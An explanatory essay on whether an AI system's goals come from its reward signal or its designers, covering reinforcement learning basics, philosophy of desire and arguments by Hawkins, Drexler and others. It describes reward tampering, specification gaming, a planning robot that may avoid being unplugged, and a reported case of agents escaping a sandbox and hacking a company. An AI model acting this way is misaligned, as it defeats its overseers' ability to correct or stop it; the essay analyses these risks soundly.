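# Do an AI system's goals come from its reward signal or from its designers?

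## Learning from reward, and the three questions in dispute

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, the result is scored with a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine so that high rewards become more frequent. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) lists some of the method's achievements: superhuman play at video games, mastery of chess and Go, robots with complex manual skills, and language models that can reason about mathematics.

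We naturally talk about such machines as if they wanted things, saying that the chess program wants to win or that the robot wants to pick up the cup. Writers disagree about whether this talk is accurate and, if it is, where the wants come from. Some hold that a learning machine has no motives unless its designers build them in. Others hold that a reward signal produces motives by itself, but they disagree about whether the machine comes to desire reward or something else. The answer matters to anyone who builds a powerful AI system and hopes to choose what it will pursue.

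### A robot that puts trash in a bin

Suppose designers want an office robot to keep the floor clear of trash, and they let it learn how instead of programming every movement. At each moment the robot is in some *state*, which includes where it stands, what lies nearby, and whether its gripper holds anything. It can take one of several *actions*, such as rolling forward or opening the gripper. The action leads to a new state, and the cycle repeats. The robot's *policy* is its mapping from states to actions. In a modern robot the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's internal numbers, called weights.

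The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to what the robot does. Suppose the designers choose 1 whenever a piece of trash drops into the bin and 0 at every other step. The *reward signal* is the stream of numbers that the learning algorithm receives, such as 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. In this example, the stream comes from a camera above the bin, with software that recognises trash on its way in.

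An algorithm that counted only the next number would rate rolling towards a cup no higher than spinning on the spot, since both earn 0. So the algorithm works with the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If γ is 0.9 and the robot grips a cup, turns to the bin and drops the cup in, for rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. A detour of two steps would delay the reward to the fifth step and cut the return to about 0.66. Chance also affects the return, because the cup may slip, so the usual aim is a policy with the highest *expected* return, the average over all possible outcomes.

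The reward function in this example does not include speed, yet training will favour a quick robot, entirely because of γ. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, shows the effect in a tiny corridor with a reward of 1 at one end. With γ at 0, only the last step into the goal has value. With γ at 1, every action is equally good, since the agent can still reach the goal however long it takes. At 0.9, the best policy is the shortest path. Murphy leaves the choice of both γ and the reward function to the designer.

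The robot can learn only from what it tries. In a common method, it usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. If it never happens to drop anything into the bin, every reward is 0 and the algorithm has nothing to learn from. Designers often respond by adding smaller rewards for signs of progress, and these added rewards are one source of problems.

### Four things that people call the goal

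Ask what the trash robot's goal is and there are four candidates, which even specialists run together.

| Candidate | In the trash robot |
| --- | --- |
| The designers' intention | A clean office floor |
| The reward function | 1 for each piece of trash that drops into the bin, otherwise 0 |
| The reward signal | The numbers that the camera and its software deliver |
| What the trained policy steers towards | Whatever outcome the robot would change its actions to keep reaching |

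A reward function can easily differ from what its designers intended. A robot that tips the bin over and fills it again earns more reward than one that cleans the floor once and stops. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it over and over instead of playing the match. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated task in a way the designers did not intend.

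The reward signal can also differ from the reward function. The camera's software may count a passing shadow as trash, or the robot may find that dangling a cup on a string in front of the lens brings in a steady run of 1s while the bin stays empty. The robot might also interfere with the software itself. This is called *reward tampering*, which means interfering with the process that computes or delivers the reward.

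Even when intention, function and signal all agree, the policy may pursue a different goal. If every piece of trash during training was a white paper cup, a policy that gathers trash and a policy that gathers white objects earn the same reward, and no one can tell them apart until the robot encounters, say, a white envelope that isn't trash. If the robot then skilfully throws the envelope away, this is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Amir and colleagues raise a similar caution about experiments on learning, where an experimenter cannot be sure that the subjects' preferences match those implied by the reward on offer.

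The standard vocabulary makes these gaps easy to miss. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports that in the usual mathematical description of a task, a reward function represents the agent's goal. Murphy likewise defines the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward. This is harmless as a definition of the problem, since it fixes what would count as a solution, but it is not evidence about what a trained network steers towards. Murphy's overview also doesn't settle where the goal is located. In the opening diagram, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its state with an internal goal, but some pages later the user defines the reward function to encourage the behaviour they want.

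In the strict sense, a system's *goal* is what it steers towards, meaning that it would change its actions if they stopped leading there. Psychologists test for this in rats by moving the water in a maze. A *motivation*, or *motive*, is whatever inside the system favours actions because of what the system expects them to lead to.

### Learning what to do and learning what will happen

Learning algorithms also differ in what they store. A *model-free* algorithm learns what to do directly from reward. After enough trips, the robot has a strong tendency to turn left at the desk when it is holding a cup, and no part of it needs to predict where the left turn leads. A *model-based* algorithm learns to predict which state and reward follow each action, then plans by comparing possible sequences of actions. The practical reason to learn predictions is that model-free learning can take a very large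 number of trials, as both Murphy and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) point out. If somebody moves the bin, the model-free robot keeps driving to the old spot until repeated zero rewards have removed the habit, while the model-based robot can plan a new route as soon as its predictions include the new location. The two robots also differ in a way that matters for the question of motives. The model-based robot contains an explicit estimate of reward, which its planner uses to pick actions, so describing it as acting for the sake of predicted reward is close to literal, whereas the same description of the model-free robot needs an argument.

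### How developers make language models, and where reward enters

The first stage of training a language model, called *pretraining*, uses no reward. A network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. According to the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic pretrained these models on publicly available web content, on datasets both public and private, and on text that other models had produced. A network trained this way can continue almost any kind of text, including text by and about people pursuing goals.

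Reward comes in afterwards, and the terms used for the trash robot still apply. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the network as the policy. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the state is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", so the next state is "The color of the sky is". The same paper points out that ordinary writing has no ready-made reward, such as trash in a bin or a final score, so developers have to construct a reward function from data.

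A reward signal can be built from ratings. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people pick which of several answers they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The reward model then scores the language model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that this stage needs no example answers to copy once the reward model exists. Another AI model can supply the ratings instead of people. Anthropic uses crowd workers, hired through data-work platforms, to choose between outputs. It says the aim of its later training is an assistant whose behaviour fits the values the company sets out in a document called "Claude's constitution".

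The reward can diverge from the designers' intention at more points here than it can with the trash robot. The intention is written in a document, raters apply their own judgement, and a network approximates the raters. That network is the reward function. Its developers can test it on as many answers as they like, but they cannot simply read it, as the trash robot's designers can read theirs.

The other main way is to use tasks with answers that a program can check. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) has a simple example. The model has to find a path through a graph and put its final answer in a marked box, and the reward function compares that answer with the true path. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* maintains that even in mathematics there is no oracle for correctness and the reward still has to come from data. That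 seems too strong here, because the experimenters already have the right answer, though it is fair for problems whose answers nobody knows. The check ignores everything before the box, so any reasoning that ends in the right answer earns the same reward. A model that never reaches a right answer gets zero reward on every attempt.

Current systems rely heavily on this kind of training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, to try different strategies and to recognise their own mistakes. OpenAI also reports that it improved the model's alignment through changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. A *grader* is the program, model or person that scores a system's output. So at least one leading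 developer treats reward as one of several ways to align a model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes all this as model-free learning. In its account, predicting the environment is trivial, because each step only appends a token. The hard part is predicting what people will prefer, and the reward model that does this supplies reward but takes no part in planning. This is right about the training algorithm, but the network itself may be able to predict what will earn reward even though nobody built a planner into it, because its pretraining text contains plenty about exams, graders and reinforcement learning. The trash robot starts from random weights, so it begins without this knowledge.

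### Three questions

**Does a learning system acquire any goal if nobody supplies a source of one?** Without a reward function, the trash robot's algorithm has nothing to increase, so the robot keeps moving more or less at random. Some people generalise from cases like this and hold that learning alone gives a machine knowledge and skill, while its motives have to come from its designers. Others hold that ordinary training supplies motives that nobody designed. Some machines generate reward internally, for instance from novelty, and explore with no external reward, although somebody still had to write the rule for novelty. Part of the dispute is over what counts as supplying a source, since the person who wrote "1 for each piece of trash" supplied a reward function but may not have supplied a motive.

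**If training runs on reward, is reward what the system comes to want?** Suppose the trained robot understands its situation and can either press a button that sends a stream of 1s to the learning algorithm while the floor stays dirty, or clean the floor with the camera unplugged. One position is that a sufficiently capable agent will come to want the reward and will press the button. Another is that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it, through the small weight changes a policy gradient algorithm makes, so the robot may end up caring about getting trash into bins and be indifferent to the signal. Experimenters have looked for language models that are *reward-seekers*, meaning that they represent their reward or grader and choose the actions they believe will earn reward.

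**How far do designers determine the system's goals?** The most confident answer draws on the reward hypothesis, the claim that maximising a sum of rewards can capture everything people mean by goals. On that view, the designers' job is to write the right reward function. A rival position is that many different goals fit any one reward signal, as the white cups example suggests, so even a perfect function does not settle which goal the system learns. The answer also depends on whether reward itself becomes the system's goal. If it does, designers can predict the goal quite well, though hardly any of them intended it. Another position gives more weight to the designers' other decisions, such as the pretraining text, the range of tasks and the discount factor. Amir and colleagues observe that in typical applications the designer fixes the state representation in advance, as well as the reward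 signal. This can matter a great deal. For example, a robot whose sensors do not register colour will never learn to collect white things.

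## What it takes for a system to have a goal

Suppose a system's goal is whatever it would change its actions to keep reaching. This definition leaves open how quickly the actions have to change, and whether it matters if the system learned to act that way or was built to. People who disagree about whether reward gives a machine goals often answer these questions differently.

Abel and Ho start from two properties of goals. First, goals control rational behaviour. Someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon will plan her training, eat well and turn up at the starting line, because these make her more likely to run the race. Goals differ from desires, which may never affect what a person does, and from habits, which may not be rational. Second, goals are compositional, meaning that they combine with each other and with knowledge. If the runner also wants to avoid injury, she still goes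 on practice runs but lengthens them gradually. If she then learns that stretching prevents injuries, she starts to stretch without needing to be rewarded for it.

Combining goals is different from combining the behaviours that serve them. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that knows one path to a big cheese and a small blue one, and another path to the big cheese and a small pink one. If the rat averages the two paths, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals and then plan a route. Abel and Ho don't offer their two properties as necessary and sufficient conditions, so a system that lacks one of them could still have a goal of some sort.

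### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists test for goals in animals with *outcome devaluation*. They train an animal to work for something, make that thing worthless to the animal, and see whether it still works for it.

In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005), Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson describe a 1981 experiment in which Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some of the rats then ate pellets and were injected afterward with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Over several rounds, they ate less and less. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. Then all the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had become ill after eating pellets pressed it less than the others.

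The test works only if no pellets arrive in the final stage. If they did, each press would bring a nasty taste, and the rat would learn to press less by ordinary trial and error. Without them, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately in order to press less, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. In *Actions and Habits*, Dickinson and Pérez accordingly define an action as goal-directed if the animal desires the outcome and believes that the action causes it.

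Animals do not always pass this test. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler version, in which mice fill up on a flavoured drink before being tested. Mice with only a little training pressed the lever less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on a different one. After long training, animals often keep pressing regardless, which psychologists call a habit. Repeated reward can therefore produce an action that no longer depends on wanting the outcome, which counts against the view that rewarding an action simply builds up a desire for what it brings.

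The test's results can also be ambiguous. Dickinson and Pérez hold that goal-directed control and habit run in parallel and add up, so a single lever press can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for a sugar solution. Half the rats had the injection straight after their one session with sugar, and half had it six hours later. The next day, the rats with the immediate injection performed the second action less than the others, but the first action about as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test did cut back on the first action. Apparently a rat has to taste the sugar again and discover that it now dislikes it before it performs the first action less. An animal that fails the test may therefore have no goal, or it may have a goal and not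 yet have found out that the outcome is worthless. Likewise, a planning program will keep fetching something until its own estimate of that thing's value changes.

### Does a goal have to be learned?

The philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to know how a thought can explain behaviour when nerves and muscles already explain the movement. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the answer with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is whatever made the fall turn on the heater rather than the washing machine, in this case the work of the person who wired the thermostat.

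Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty. Learning connects the state of its visual system that indicates red pellets to pecking. That state now causes pecking because of what it indicates, and for Dretske this is enough to call the state a belief and the pecking an action. He excluded thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, because a designer made the connection in the thermostat and evolution made it in the plant. In 1993 he argued that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing artificial is a product of learning, a conclusion that now looks wrong.

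According to Dretske, an animal's tendency to strengthen whatever movements bring about a stimulus R is a pure desire for R. A bird trained with food pellets therefore desires tasty food before training starts, and the pellets teach it how to satisfy that desire. Reward creates beliefs and skills on this view, but it can't create the most basic desires, because nothing would work as a reward without them.

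Two of Ludwig's objections to the theory matter here. First, we would explain a person's actions by his reasons even if he had come into existence five minutes ago and had no history of learning. Second, he argues that a belief has no fixed effect on behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may insult you back, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. Learning that ties one internal state to one movement cannot explain this. In Abel and Ho's terms, Dretske's simple model lacks compositionality, so it describes habits better than goals.

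Butlin (2022) thinks in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it guessed a label for each image, and the algorithm compared the guess with the correct label and adjusted the weights. Patterns inside the network that correlated with pandas came to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. This satisfies Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

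Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a model-free system that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. DQN estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*, namely the return it can expect after taking that action. After each move the algorithm shifts the estimate in the direction of an error:

$$R + \gamma Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and a′ is the action that looks best there. Suppose the trash robot learned this way and values dropping a cup into the bin at 1 but turning towards the bin at 0. The next time it turns, the reward is 0, but with γ at 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the value of turning goes up. Later the value of gripping the cup goes up as well, so the robot comes to grip cups because doing so lets it drop them into the bin.

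According to Butlin, a system is an agent if it has this sensitivity to *instrumental value*. It must have learned to choose outputs that promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode, and that learning must have used information about how its outputs change later inputs. AlexNet is not an agent, because its labels never affected which image came next. If engineers trained a second network to copy DQN's recorded moves, the copy would not be an agent either, though it would play the same game. A DQN that has stopped learning is still an agent, because its moves came from this kind of learning.

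Butlin treats being an agent and having a goal as the same thing, so on his account, almost by definition, training on reward creates a goal, which is to get more reward. A goal in this sense is a standard for judging how well a system is doing, so it doesn't follow that DQN wants reward. Butlin says his account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what separates goal-directed action from habit in animals.

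Butlin's reliance on history also has a drawback. He accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. That may be a reasonable way to use the word, but the replica would do exactly what the original would have done. For someone predicting what a machine will do next, its training history is evidence about its goals, but its current state is what matters if they can inspect it.

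### Desire as whatever counts as a reward

Timothy Schroeder, at first alone and later with Nomy Arpaly, developed Dretske's idea about desire into a full theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) presents it, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A "reward" here is anything that sets off this kind of learning, whether or not anybody earned it. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) repeats Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner steps forward, and she smiles. On this theory, if Juan's brain responds with a signal that makes the step more likely next time, he desired the smile or the approval behind it.

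The theory's appeal is clearest in the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. Many philosophers define desire as a disposition to act so as to bring something about, and by that definition Radioman desires that radios be on. Schroeder and Arpaly can deny that he does, because they think desire requires more than a disposition to act. A trained network might likewise have countless dispositions to act and no desires.

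The same feature makes the theory hard to believe in other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could desire sunny days, provided that it represented them and learned in the right way. The reviewer of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder shifts between two meanings of "reward". Psychologists use the word for what causes reinforcement, but it ordinarily means getting something you worked for or deserve. If these are different, a theory of reinforcement need not tell us what desire is.

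Pober accepts the general approach but identifies desires with a different part of the system. A reward-learning system compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected, and learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part that registers received reward, while Pober identifies them with the part that predicts reward. In his example, Marge is sure she will hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The original theory seems to imply that she desired frog legs all along, because she was already disposed to find them rewarding. On Pober's version, the desire begins when she comes to expect something good from them.

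This difference is large for machines. In the trash robot, the camera's software registers the reward received, and the learned values predict it. If the robot's desire lies in the software, the designers wrote it when they wrote the reward function. If it lies in the learned values, training produced it, and it may not match what the designers wrote. Machines also differ from animals in where the reward system is located. An animal's is part of its brain, whereas the grader that scores a language model is usually a separate program that is not deployed with the model. On the original theory, it is hard to see how the deployed network alone could have desires.

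### Goals as useful descriptions

Daniel Dennett requires much less. On his account, something has beliefs and goals if we can predict its behaviour well enough by treating it as having them, which he calls taking the *intentional stance* towards it. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts this as a minimal standard. We predict a chess program better if we suppose that it is trying to capture the queen. Supposing that a pocket calculator is trying to get its sums right doesn't improve our predictions, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining. Dung adds that these patterns of behaviour are real and don't depend on the observer.

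A thermostat just about qualifies as having a goal. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* uses one to illustrate how thoughts guide a system to its goal: the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will do this, and closes the switch. The same text rejects this kind of description for a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime or two nickels. Someone had described the machine's state after the first nickel as a simple analogue of a desire for another nickel, but the machine does nothing to get one.

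By Dennett's standard, reward, a programmer or pretraining can each give a system a goal just by making its behaviour regular enough. Dung thinks that we can sometimes usefully treat reinforcement learning systems as aiming to maximise reward, and that we best predict large pretrained models by treating them as aiming at accurate text prediction. But several descriptions can predict a system's behaviour equally well. For a system that plays a ball game, "it wants a high score" and "it wants to keep the ball in play" may predict the same moves in every ordinary game. This makes it hard to say which goal the system has, even though the intentional stance makes it easy to say that it has one.

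Dung therefore distinguishes a higher level of goal-directedness, in which a system represents how good each outcome is, separately represents which actions lead to it, and combines the two to choose an action. Researchers use the devaluation test to look for something close to this in rats.

### Six systems compared

The accounts give different verdicts on particular machines. Some of the verdicts below are the philosophers' own, such as Dretske's on the thermostat and Butlin's on the pretrained model. The rest follow from their definitions, some less certainly than others.

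| System | Devaluation test | Dretske | Butlin | Schroeder | Dennett |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Fails | No | No | No | Barely |
| Lookup table, written by hand | Fails | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model-free game player | Fails until it relearns | Yes | Yes | Arguably, while learning | Yes |
| Planner with a learned model | Passes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Pretrained language model | No obvious outcome to devalue | Yes | No | No | Yes |
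| Language agent trained on tasks | Can pass | Yes | Yes | Arguably, while learning | Yes |

The lookup table lists the best action for every possible situation, as entered by a programmer who already knew the answers, so it scores perfectly. In a small enough world, a model-free learner can also store what it has learned in a table. If its learning is then stopped, the two tables might contain exactly the same actions. Dretske and Butlin would say that only the learned table has goals, while Dennett would have to treat them alike. Both tables fail the devaluation test because neither contains any information about outcomes that could change when an outcome loses its value.

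The planner is the clearest case of a system with a goal. Butlin describes an algorithm, R-Max, that keeps one table of what follows each action and another of the reward in each state, then looks a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the most rewarding sequence. If an entry in the reward table changes, its plans change at once. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems which search ahead with a model in this way can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Schroeder's theory, however, fits the planner less well than it fits the game player. R-Max records rewards as facts about the world, and no reward directly strengthens an action, so it is doubtful that this is reward-based learning in Schroeder's sense.

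A pretrained language model learns much as AlexNet did. Its predictions don't affect which training text comes next, so it can't learn to choose a word for what that word makes possible later. Butlin concludes that it isn't an agent. When people use the model to write a long passage, its words become part of its later input, but this training didn't teach it to exploit that. It can write a convincing story about a rat that gives up on a lever, which shows that it can represent the pursuit of a goal, but not that it pursues one.

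A language agent trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as editing files and running programs meets Butlin's conditions, because its actions affect what it sees next and the training scores the whole sequence. It can also pass a kind of devaluation test. If a user tells it halfway through a report that nobody needs the report any more, and it stops writing, then it was steering towards finishing the report. But that goal came from the user's instruction. To find out whether the agent also steers towards reward, an experimenter would have to devalue the grader's score.

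An instruction may be enough to give a system a desire, even without training on tasks. *AI Wellbeing*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, discusses Smallville, a simulated town in which each character is a language model connected to a file of memories and plans. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the character has a desire on most philosophical theories, because a stored sentence with the right content plays the right part in producing the behaviour. Their claim is about the whole system, including the memory file, not the language model alone. If they are right, a machine can get a desire from one sentence that somebody wrote, without being rewarded for holding parties.

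### Does anything have to be at stake?

Many people will feel that all this misses the point, because AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, doesn't really care whether it wins, and nothing happens to it if it loses. *Desire homuncularism* builds a theory on this intuition, starting from Dennett's later view that genuine minds need parts with simpler forms of caring of their own. A stereotypical corporation still pursues profit when an employee is replaced, but a volunteer club's goals shift when a member is replaced, because they are made up of what its members want. The theory likens living things to the club and AlphaGo to the corporation. It doesn't limit real caring to biology, but current language models may lack it too. They may be what Keith Frankish calls "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a great deal and want nothing.

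Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a fairly good reply if caring means having feelings. They argue that a person could act purely from duty, without pleasure, and still desire to do the right thing. We could also know that visiting aliens had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. Neither point answers the claim about parts that care, which is about how a system is organised rather than what it feels.

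A system can steer toward a goal without caring about it, and it may still resist being shut down. *Desire homuncularism* suggests instead that a system indifferent to its goals would be more like a tool and easier to shut down safely. But suppose a robot that puts trash in a bin is a capable planner and can foresee that someone will unplug it. It predicts that less trash will then reach the bin, so it may plan to avoid being unplugged, even if none of its parts care about anything.

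The objection is stronger when it concerns which goal a system has. False numbers in a spreadsheet might satisfy a corporation that pursues only profit, whereas to fool the club you would have to fool every member. Similarly, if the trash robot's goal depends on a single camera, a cup on a string satisfies it as well as a clean floor does, so it is hard to say the goal was ever about the floor.

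## The argument that motives must be designed in

Jeff Hawkins, in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), argues that an intelligent machine will want nothing unless somebody makes it want something. Hawkins co-founded the handheld computer company Palm and later took up neuroscience, where he studies the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the mammalian brain. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

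1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world.
2. A model has no motives, just as a map has no wish to go anywhere.
3. In animals, motives come from older parts of the brain, and a machine will lack these unless someone builds an equivalent.
4. Therefore a machine will have motives only if its designers go out of their way to add them.

In his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Jeff Hawkins compares this kind of model to an architect's model of a house. People can use it to see the view from the garden, or work out how far the garage is from the pool, before the house is built. It would help someone get to the pool, but it gives them no reason to prefer the pool to the garage. Hawkins thinks the neocortex is similar. In his book, he imagines a conversation in which the older brain areas tell the neocortex they are hungry. The neocortex calmly offers two routes to food, one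 along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The older areas react to "tiger" with alarm, which rules out the second route.

Hawkins concludes that intelligent machines are not an existential threat. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, he told the podcaster Sam Harris that the machines would have only the part of the brain we give them, the neocortex. In Hawkins's view, a machine could do catastrophic harm in pursuit of a goal only if it accepted our first request, ignored all the later ones, and controlled enough resources to stop us from intervening. He can't see why anyone would design a machine like that.

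### How far the comparison with a map goes

The first premise is a definition, and other people define intelligence differently. One well-known definition is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a machine without goals could not be intelligent. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, rejects that definition as too narrow in *The Resource Frame* (2026), because writing an insightful answer to a question is surely intelligent behaviour. He seems right, but we can't learn from a definition what machines people will build. Hawkins himself expects useful machines to have motives. He wants robots that can build a settlement on Mars, and he notes that they would be no use if they lay around in the sun all day.

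The second premise is true of a finished map, but less clearly true of whatever makes the map. Hawkins says that we learn a new house by walking from room to room and opening the doors. In a later interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, he adds that each of the neocortex's roughly 150,000 columns has an output that drives movement. A learner that explores like this has to decide where to go next. It could move at random, without a goal, as a robot vacuum cleaner can, but it would then take a very long time to learn anything complicated. Hawkins could reply that the older brain areas choose where to go. In that case the neocortex needs them to become intelligent, and designers can't simply leave them out.

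Many neuroscientists would object to the anatomy in the third premise. The neocortex is closely related to a structure in birds and reptiles, so it isn't really new, and it depends on supposedly older regions for much of what it does. This undermines the picture of a rational layer on top of a reptile's brain, but the argument mostly still holds, because it only needs the part that learns to be different from the part that determines what is good or bad. This is plausible because a learner that starts from nothing has no way to tell that making friends is good and being eaten by a lion is bad.

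The conclusion can mean two things. One is that a machine has no motives if nothing in its design or training makes some outcomes better than others, which the premises support. The other is that a machine has only the motives its designers chose. Hawkins can be reassured only if this second claim is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because designers who add one motive may also introduce others.

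### Machines that never had to survive

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make a related argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured animals that had them. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to have a survival instinct or a drive to dominate. They add that intelligence and dominance don't always go together even in animals, since orangutans are clever but mostly solitary, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, applies the same reasoning to aliens. Intelligent aliens would almost certainly have evolved, so they would probably share some of our selfishness and hunger for power, whereas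 a machine might not.

In an essay first published in November 2025 as *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler examines what training selects for. Developers keep the network weights that reduce errors, the network designs that learn efficiently and the training methods that reliably produce useful systems. None of these choices depends on whether a particular system lasts. A network that performs badly halfway through training still provides information for the next adjustment, whereas an animal that dies young leaves no descendants. Developers can also start a copy of a model for one task and delete it afterwards. Drexler expects such systems to apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role, which he calls *responsive agency*.

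He compares this to the breeding of dogs and cattle, which people selected for being useful and pleasant. He therefore worries less about machines that fight to survive than about machines that please us in harmful ways, as social media feeds do when companies optimise them for engagement.

Drexler accepts that AI systems might come to pursue goals through reinforcement learning, imitating people or a design that keeps a goal in place over time. He calls this *contingent* agency, because designers can avoid it by changing the conditions that produce it. This makes his position easier to defend than Hawkins's, since he needs only one workable design to show that highly capable AI can be safe. But companies might not choose a safe design, and many now train agents on long tasks. An agent interrupted halfway through such a task is likely to earn less reward, so this training could favour avoiding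 interruptions until the task is over, though it wouldn't favour surviving afterwards.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry builds on Drexler and says that we use the word "goal" for two very different things. The goals of evolved creatures are lasting drives that they have in every situation, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, while the goals of digital systems are narrow targets that depend on the context. Boudry points out that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything.

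This is true, but it tells us little about what the model will do once somebody asks. In the comments below Boudry's essay, one reader objects that AI agents now pursue goals over longer and longer periods. Another describes an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If that description is accurate, the agents did this without any evolved survival instinct. Boudry may well be right that machines lack evolved drives, but that doesn't offer much protection.

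### Stronger responses without self-interest

*Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a post on the blog Judgment Misguided, makes a similar case about reinforcement learning. It responds to *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a *Science* article by Michael Cohen and colleagues, who warn that a capable agent trained on reward would try to take control of its reward.

According to the post, this misunderstands how reinforcement works. A learner has a set of possible responses to each situation, and each response has a strength that determines how likely it is. Suppose the trash robot turns left at the desk half the time. A left turn leads to a reward, and the algorithm raises the probability of turning left to 0.6. The robot doesn't have to like the reward, expect it or even detect it for this to work. We could drop the word "reward" and say that some events make the preceding response more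 likely.

The post argues that engineers could build a system with self-interest, but only by adding it deliberately. The system would need to represent its long-term goals and rate how well each possible outcome fits them. According to the post, there is little reason to build this, because the system would do no better at its task and might get distracted by other sources of reward. The post adds that engineers who did it anyway should also build in morality, by fixing in advance how much weight the system gives to effects on others.

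This accurately describes model-free learning, and it usefully corrects the idea that a reward must be something the learner enjoys. But the extra machinery would probably bring some benefit. A system that predicts outcomes and rates them is close to being a model-based planner, which adapts faster when somebody moves the bin. Engineers therefore have good reasons to build planners even if they have no interest in giving a machine motives. Animals also do more than the post's list of responses suggests. The rats that pressed a lever less after the pellets had made them ill were taking the outcome into account.

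Even if the post is right that reward creates no desire for reward, reward could still create other motives. An available response might be a simple movement such as turning left, but in a capable network it might also be working out how to get a cup into the bin and then doing it. Strengthening that response makes the network pursue a goal more often.

### What to put in the judge

Suppose intelligence and motives are separate, as Hawkins thinks, and engineers build a machine in two parts. A planner learns a model of the world and proposes plans. A judge rates the plans, much as the older brain areas in Hawkins's story reject the field with the tigers. Some AI safety researchers accept this picture but don't find it reassuring, because somebody has to write the judge's code.

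Robots that are supposed to build a settlement on Mars would need something to judge their plans. If the judge were a second intelligent machine that understood the world, it would need motives of its own, and we'd have to ask where those came from. A neural network trained to recognise good plans might do this without having motives, but someone would have to train it on examples that prepared it for any plan a clever planner might devise. The other option is a fairly simple program written by people, with no concept of Mars.

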